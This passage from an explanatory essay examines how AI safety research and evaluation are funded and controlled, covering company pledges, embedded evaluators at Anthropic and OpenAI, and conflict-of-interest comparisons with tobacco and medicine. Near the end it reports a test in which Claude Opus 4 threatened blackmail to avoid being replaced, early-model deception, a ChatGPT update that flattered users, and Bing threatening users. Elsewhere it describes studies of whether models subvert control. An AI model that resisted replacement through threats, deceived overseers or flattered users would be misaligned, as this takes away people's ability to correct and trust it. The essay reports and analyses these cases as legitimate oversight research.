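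The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the July 2023 total would be less than 1 per cent of what the company had three years later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received even this share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing time. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year into the planned four years, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

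Superalignment is hard to explain as pure marketing, because Leike gave safety as his reason for resigning and the team published real research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. But OpenAI got the good publicity in July 2023 at no cost and faced no penalty for failing to deliver. It disbanded the team when it changed its mind, whereas a university researcher with tenure still has a job after a donor breaks a promise.

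### Joint funds and governments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. That October, the forum announced a fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research, with money from the four companies, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two foundations. In January of the same year, Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about a thousand times as much.

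Government funding was larger. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that is now the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart had only about $10 million in its first full year. In the same period, the National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe AI, partly funded by Open Philanthropy.

Britain's Alignment Project combines government, corporate and philanthropic money. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from a group that included the Canadian government, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and Schmidt's foundation. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI had promised £5.6 million, about a fifth. This is probably a better way for a company to support outside research than hiring people or choosing whom to fund, because a public body runs the competition and the company provides only a minority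 of the money.

No public accounts cover the whole field, so the best available figures come from the funders one at a time.

| Source | Latest figure | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Testing and research on serious AI risks, including misuse |
| Open Philanthropy | $40 million offered in 2025 | One round of grants for technical safety research |
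| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly Tallinn's money | About $34 million in 2025 | Mainly groups that work on AI risk |
| Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | Grants to researchers in several countries |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | More than $10 million since 2023 | Grants to independent researchers |
| Frontier AI companies | Not public | Their own safety teams |

These figures do not add up to a yearly total, because some cover one year and others several. The missing figure in the last row may well be the largest. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, some 600 of them on technical research, compared with a total of about 400 people in 2022. If the frontier companies employ 300 of the technical researchers, and each costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and computing, company spending would be $300 million a year, more than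 everything else in the table. Both the number of researchers and the cost of each are guesses.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers might also help people control a much more powerful system, and a company can call it either safety work or product development. On any definition, spending on safety is small compared with the more than $300 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on data centres and other capital projects in 2025.

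### Paying for the work and controlling it

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company can still depend on it in other ways. To test whether an unreleased model deceives its overseers, the evaluator needs the company's permission, usually has to work on the company's computers, and may need permission again to publish. Independence therefore depends on who pays, who grants access, who chooses the staff and who can cut or delay the report.

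METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and no donations from people who work at frontier ones. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its first big grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED that raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was roughly $17 million. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes the funded work as testing whether frontier systems can act as autonomous agents.

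METR used to have a looser rule on gifts from individual employees of AI companies. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. Giving them up closed off a source of funding for METR, which could have used about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

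METR still accepts one benefit from the companies, free use of their models in what it calls significant quantities. It could hardly test the models without this, but it also uses them for its own research and engineering, so its work would become more expensive if a company withdrew the offer.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a trial risk assessment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR conceded that its need to stay on good terms with the companies had affected the process, including how hard it argued over redactions. In this case, the published version left out little of importance.

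### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", as Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and report their conclusions. It also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

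An assessment that METR had begun in August showed how much this last power can matter. To examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR's staff worked the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

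Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the top and lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it removed the evidence because the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible for a company concerned about safety, but a company protecting trade secrets would give the same one.

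A committee of British MPs asked to see more, but in a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to hand over either the full report or the missing information (White, 2026). "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote.

A doubling of speed is alarming to anyone worried about runaway self-improvement, and the finding led to calls for new regulation. It is also excellent news for investors, and it came out on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic did not pay METR for the finding, which rules out the crudest suspicion. But much of the evidence is missing, so readers have to trust METR on a result that Anthropic had reason to like.

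### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work within the company: METR; Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings.

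| Arrangement | Staff or length | What the outsiders examine | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | Risks, using internal tools and information | Anthropic can redact set categories of information but cannot veto findings |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what its employees say |
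| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in one large training run, then the systems that monitor models | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

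Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides each request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

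Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Mowshowitz thought that all four were good choices but that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's role looked to him like ordinary contract work.

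Other researchers were harsher. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

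Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo, one of its assessors, were quarrelling in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the limits on its access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. Apollo could complain because it had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had called an essential part of the deal. That right at least allows an evaluator to warn readers when a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

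Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise. The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison the week Amodei first made it, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR itself had reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside.

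In the October terms Anthropic gave up any veto, which answered some of this but not the point about authority. American national banks pay fees to the agency that examines them, so the money comes from the industry there too. The examiners are independent because a bank cannot stop paying them, pick different ones or ask them to leave. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. By this measure, a compulsory levy and a legal right of entry would make evaluators more independent than refusing company money would. Anthropic has said that it will propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

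### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. The company raised another $580 million in 2022, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried was by then also a large donor to AI safety groups. Several of the people who funded AI safety research therefore stood to profit if Anthropic did well.

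Someone who accepts the capture explanation would find this damning, because on that view donors pay campaigners to demand strict rules, the rules favour the safety-minded company, and the donors' shares rise. The problem also applies to METR, which accepts grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, and most of that fund's money comes from Tallinn. METR's ban covers employees of frontier companies but not their shareholders.

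The order of events counts against this account. Tallinn was supporting the Singularity Institute about a decade before Anthropic existed, and Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. Some of the causes they support would also greatly reduce the value of the shares if they succeeded. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and helped to found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. An investor seeking favourable regulation would not normally fund a campaign to stop the main research of a company he has invested in.

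A subtler bias is more likely. A donor who thinks Anthropic is the best hope for safe AI will tend to buy its shares and fund people who agree, without thinking about the share price. Groups that want a grant from such a donor may hesitate to criticise the company. Moskovitz reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle in 2025 to reduce his conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally from that stake, but his charities still have more to give away when Anthropic's value rises.

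Anthropic's flotation could fund much larger donations than past donors made. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's founders had all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had promised shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. At the first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, 1 per cent of Anthropic is worth $17.5 billion, over fifty times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by 2023.

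Much of this money will go to global health, animals and other causes. But if even a small part goes to AI safety, people who work at one frontier company will become the main funders of research on all frontier companies. METR can refuse their money because other donors want to support it. A new group with three employees and a critical view of Anthropic may not find such donors, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had withheld money because of that view.

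### The dispute over congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to start. Fellows were working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees that deal with AI. Critics told Politico that the network was steering legislators' attention away from present harms to speculative disasters, and steering legislators towards licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which had close ties to Open Philanthropy.

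Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not exist to promote any particular policy. Defenders also pointed out that outside organisations have long paid for experts to work in Congress, which has few of its own. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run such a scheme since 1973.

That scheme had its own conflict of interest. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had helped pay for a group of the association's fellows who advised senators on AI. The association said the companies had no say in which fellows were chosen or where they worked. Later that month, Politico reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

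The reports established who paid, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. An office that asks for an AI expert is already interested in AI, so even without a fellow it would probably produce more AI proposals than other offices. A fairer test would compare offices that received a fellow with offices that applied for one but narrowly missed out, and would count proposals about deepfakes and biased software as well as those about catastrophe. It should also include the fellows the technology companies helped fund, since the same suspicion applies to them.

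## Whether company money changes what research finds

In medicine, studies that a manufacturer pays for favour its product more often than other studies do, a pattern known as the funding effect. A sponsor can bias a study through its design or analysis. Even when every study is sound, sponsors can distort a field by funding some questions and ignoring others, or by keeping unwelcome findings unpublished.

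Researchers have documented all of this for tobacco and much of it for medicines. For AI, they have counted the scientists who take company money and sorted company papers by subject, but they have hardly begun to test whether the money changes results.

### Tobacco and medicines

American cigarette makers founded a research committee in 1954, saying it would pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* draws on internal documents that lawsuits forced the companies to release. These documents show that the committee's real purpose was public relations, and that from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of its funding decisions.

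A later body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, awarded grants in two ways. A scientific board reviewed the projects that received most of the money, and 70 per cent of those it approved were about indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the projects they approved were about second-hand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed in rather than what it did to them. Such studies could be accurate and still help the companies argue that non-smokers inhaled too little to matter.

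The tobacco industry still pays for little research on health. Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, found 3,186 articles with industry funding since 2008. Chemistry was the largest subject, and public health accounted for less than 2 per cent. However, China's state tobacco company helped fund more than a third of the articles, and a company that processes tobacco has ordinary reasons to study chemistry.

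Tobacco companies also withheld findings from the public. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and the company's executives chose which of the laboratory's findings to release. They held back studies indicating that the smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales.

Bero and Deborah Barnes's 1998 analysis of 106 review articles on passive smoking provides the clearest evidence about results. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Neither the quality of the reviews nor peer review explained the difference.

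The effect is smaller in medicine, but the evidence covers far more studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh, Bero and others, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review expresses each difference as a risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. The last column of the table is calculated as if 50 in every 100 of the other studies had the feature.

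| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Sponsored studies with the feature, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | About 64 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 67 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Too uncertain to say |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | About 42 |

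The last row suggests that some of the bias enters when people write up their findings. Some of the difference in results may be innocent, since a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. But a company can also favour its own drug by comparing it with a weak dose of a rival's. Lundh's team found that sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who checks only a company study's method may therefore miss the bias.

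Even partial funding from outside industry seems to affect what trials find. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding.

### How many AI researchers have company ties

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) applied the tobacco comparison to AI. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among those whose funding they could establish, 52 per cent had received a grant or award directly, and 84 per cent had some financial tie, which could be as slight as a student internship. For people who had published on the ethics of AI, the figures were 58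 and 97 per cent.

These percentages leave out more than 40 per cent of the professors, because their websites gave too little information. Among all the professors, the share with some tie was between 47 and 91 per cent. The true figure is probably below 84 per cent, because ruling out a tie takes a complete record while a single line on a CV can prove one, so professors without ties were more likely to be left out.

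Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether professors with company ties reached different conclusions, and they do not claim that the companies set out to influence anyone. They think that money and repeated contact can shift a researcher's views without any such plan. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison is also limited because lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, and nothing similar has happened to AI companies on that scale. Deaths from cigarettes are easy to count, while most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. The four universities are also among the richest in the field, so their professors may attract more company money than others.

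A narrower count, by Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, gives a much lower figure. They looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences, and found that companies had funded about 10 per cent of those published between 2018 and 2022. Of these company-funded papers, 12 per cent were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Companies may pick the best researchers, or other scientists may follow the companies' lead, but neither would make the papers wrong.

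Acknowledgements show company ties only if authors disclose them. Social media researchers also depend on companies for data, and *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from their field in *Science*, *Nature* and similar journals. About half had an author with a company tie recent enough to disclose, but a reader could find a tie in only a fifth of them. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

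*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company roles that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI start-ups. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the authors or the companies.

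Casper and colleagues argue that tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Leaving out the roles was a fault, because a legislator who knew about them might have read the article differently. But most of the roles were public knowledge, and twelve of the people who signed the article had none. Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction statement, was also hardly a neutral judge of an article that urged caution about regulating.

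### Which questions companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared what five AI companies and six American universities published about generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies' safety work was mostly about testing models and making them behave as intended before release, while research on bias came almost entirely from universities.

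Strauss and his co-authors also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people are using a product. These words appeared in 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers, and they concluded that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives more mixed results.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
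|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Factual errors and faulty code | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, but twice as much on factual errors, which annoy customers. The two groups published similarly little on persuasion and addiction, where a company has most to fear from its own findings. The counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words, so modest differences are not meaningful. Companies may also study these subjects without publishing, because only they can see how millions of people use their products.

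Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and ideas about existential risk, which in their view lead researchers to treat the model itself as the danger and neglect the business around it. Their counts cannot distinguish between these two causes, because a company would study how to control models before release whether it feared a future superintelligence or wanted a more obedient chatbot.

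Bak-Coleman's team found that papers with company ties were unusually common in research on people who share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread information. This difference is easier to connect with company interests, since a social media company would presumably rather discuss its users' mistakes than its own design. The team could not show that funding caused the difference, though, because companies may support people who already study users.

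### Google and Timnit Gebru

The best-known case of a company objecting to its own scientists' work is Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru in December 2020. Gebru co-led a Google team on AI ethics. With Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others, she had written a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text, and how easily people mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

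In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had said, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an angry email about the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

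Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Gebru's team had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Members of her team replied that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Two months later, Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper. Google said that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

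Dean's criticisms might have justified asking for revisions, but they don't explain why Google would have accepted the paper without the company's name on it. Reuters reported that month that Google had begun an extra review of papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Google failed to suppress the disputed paper, which came out in March 2021 and became one of the most cited in the field. The dispute may have had a greater effect on what colleagues chose to study next, but nobody can count the papers they decided not to write.

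Gebru has since become a prominent critic of talk about extinction, which she regards as a distraction from the harms she studied at Google. Her case supports part of the distraction explanation, because a company did resist research on present harms. But Google did so by pressuring its own staff, and warnings about extinction played no part.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, mainly to keep ideas from competitors. One employee said the company had also blocked work showing that its Gemini model did worse than rivals, as well as a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT that might have looked like retaliation. Strauss and his co-authors found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

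### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

In November 2024, the non-profit Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 per cent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

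OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until about the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who they were working for. After a contractor complained online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch also committed to withholding the solutions to 50 problems as a check.

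There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. But the value of an independent test depends on the model not having been trained on the answers, and the public had to rely on an unwritten promise about that. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent OpenAI had reported in December. Much of the gap has an ordinary explanation, since OpenAI had used more computing power in December, the released model was a different version, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. Even so, customers who remembered the 25 per cent figure were buying a weaker model than they had reason to expect.

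### When outsiders repeat a company's test

The FrontierMath scores are one of the few direct comparisons between a company's figure and an outsider's. Another involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model. In April 2025, Meta announced that the model had come second on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version that anyone could download came 32nd when the website tested it.

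*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before launching it. Publishing only the best of many results inflates a score even if every test is honest. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Drug companies used to get the same effect by running several trials and publishing only the one that worked. Several of Singh's co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

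Both examples are about ability. On safety, the most informative comparison so far may be between Anthropic and OpenAI, rivals that tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models too willing to help with simulated misuse, but it judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in a test for made-up facts. A simple funding effect would have led each company to rank its own models first, and Anthropic did not. However, each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, which gave both a good reason to soften their criticism.

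### Calling a better model a safer one

A company can also make its products look safer by choosing what to call safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting improvements in a model's general ability as progress on safety. For example, a company's larger model may get more questions right on every kind of test. If one of those tests is described as a safety test, the company can announce that its model has become safer without having done any safety research.

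To find out which tests allow this, Ren's team scored 26 chat models on general ability using a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component of the results, the weighted average that best captures how the models differ, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. The team then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on ability. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and the team counted anything below 0.4 as low.

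Two tests of how well a model satisfies people's preferences correlated with general ability, at 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. The two preference tests therefore measure much the same thing as ability tests, and a company that used them to demonstrate safety would be misleading people.

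The result depends on what counts as a safety test. Chatbot Arena mostly measures which chatbot people like, and few would call that safety. Ren and colleagues include such tests because AI companies describe fitting models to human preferences as "alignment" and list it under safety. They did not examine company announcements, so they show that safetywashing is possible but not how often it happens. The models they tested are also several generations old. And a high correlation can be good news, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. One of Ren's co-authors is Hendrycks, a leading campaigner on extinction risk who released the extinction statement, and here he accuses the field of making AI sound safer than it is.

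### Findings that embarrass the company

Defenders of company research point out that some of the most alarming results about AI models have come from the companies that sell them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported on a test in which its new model, Claude Opus 4, read fictional emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84 per cent of runs, the model threatened to expose him. Anthropic also reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it was so deceptive. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and admitted launching it even though some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off.

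OpenAI's admission that its chatbot praised bad ideas and that the company ignored warnings is better evidence of candour than a company's report of a model attempting blackmail. The blackmail report makes the product sound cunning, so someone who accepts the hype explanation can call it advertising, whereas OpenAI's admission gives nobody a reason to buy its chatbot.

Such reports cannot show how many others a company kept to itself. Casper and his co-authors point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Medical journals dealt with similar withholding of results in 2005 by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which made it easier to notice when results went unpublished. AI companies could likewise announce their safety tests before running them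 and report every result.

Company scientists, unlike outsiders, have access to the inner workings of models and to records of how people use them. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work on these systems is close to impossible without the companies' permission, so academics who want to do it must accept a conflict of interest. Strauss's team proposes reducing this dependence by giving accredited researchers limited access to usage records, with protections for users' privacy and for the companies that share the records.

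### Which way the bias would run

Cigarette makers always wanted scientists to find their product safe, but an AI company's interests are more mixed. It wants the model it is selling to score high on ability and low on danger, but some tests measure both. A model that can break into a computer network is more useful to a security firm and more dangerous in the hands of a criminal. If the hype explanation is right, a company also gains from alarming results about models that do not exist yet.

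In the known cases of interference, companies wanted research to be more reassuring about current products. Google objected to criticism of a technology it was using, and DeepMind reportedly held back unflattering comparisons. There seems to be no known case of a company pressing its scientists to make extinction sound more likely. A company might not need to if it had hired people who were already worried about it. But in surveys, industry researchers are if anything slightly less worried than academics, the opposite of what one would expect if company money produced alarm.

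Pressure to overstate the risk of extinction could also come from donors who fear it. Bero notes that public health groups tend to emphasise harm just as manufacturers tend to minimise it, and groups that campaign about AI may also emphasise harm. Donors' influence would probably show first in which questions researchers study. If a foundation pays fifty teams to look for deception in AI models, the journals will contain many examples of it, even if every team is honest and the behaviour is rare. A reader can allow for this by asking how often a model deceived anyone in ordinary use, and how hard the researchers had to work to produce the deception.

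Company ties alone do not show how worried someone is about existential risk from AI. Abdalla and Abdalla's list of technology companies includes Element AI, which Bengio co-founded, and he is among the most worried scientists in the field.

Nobody seems to have done a review for AI like the one Lundh's team did for medicine. Such a review would collect every test of dangerous behaviour that both a company and an outsider had run on the same version of a model, with the same computing power, and count how often the company's figure was lower. It would also compare outsiders funded by grants from donors worried about extinction with other outsiders. If the donors' money affected results, the first group would find more danger in the same model.
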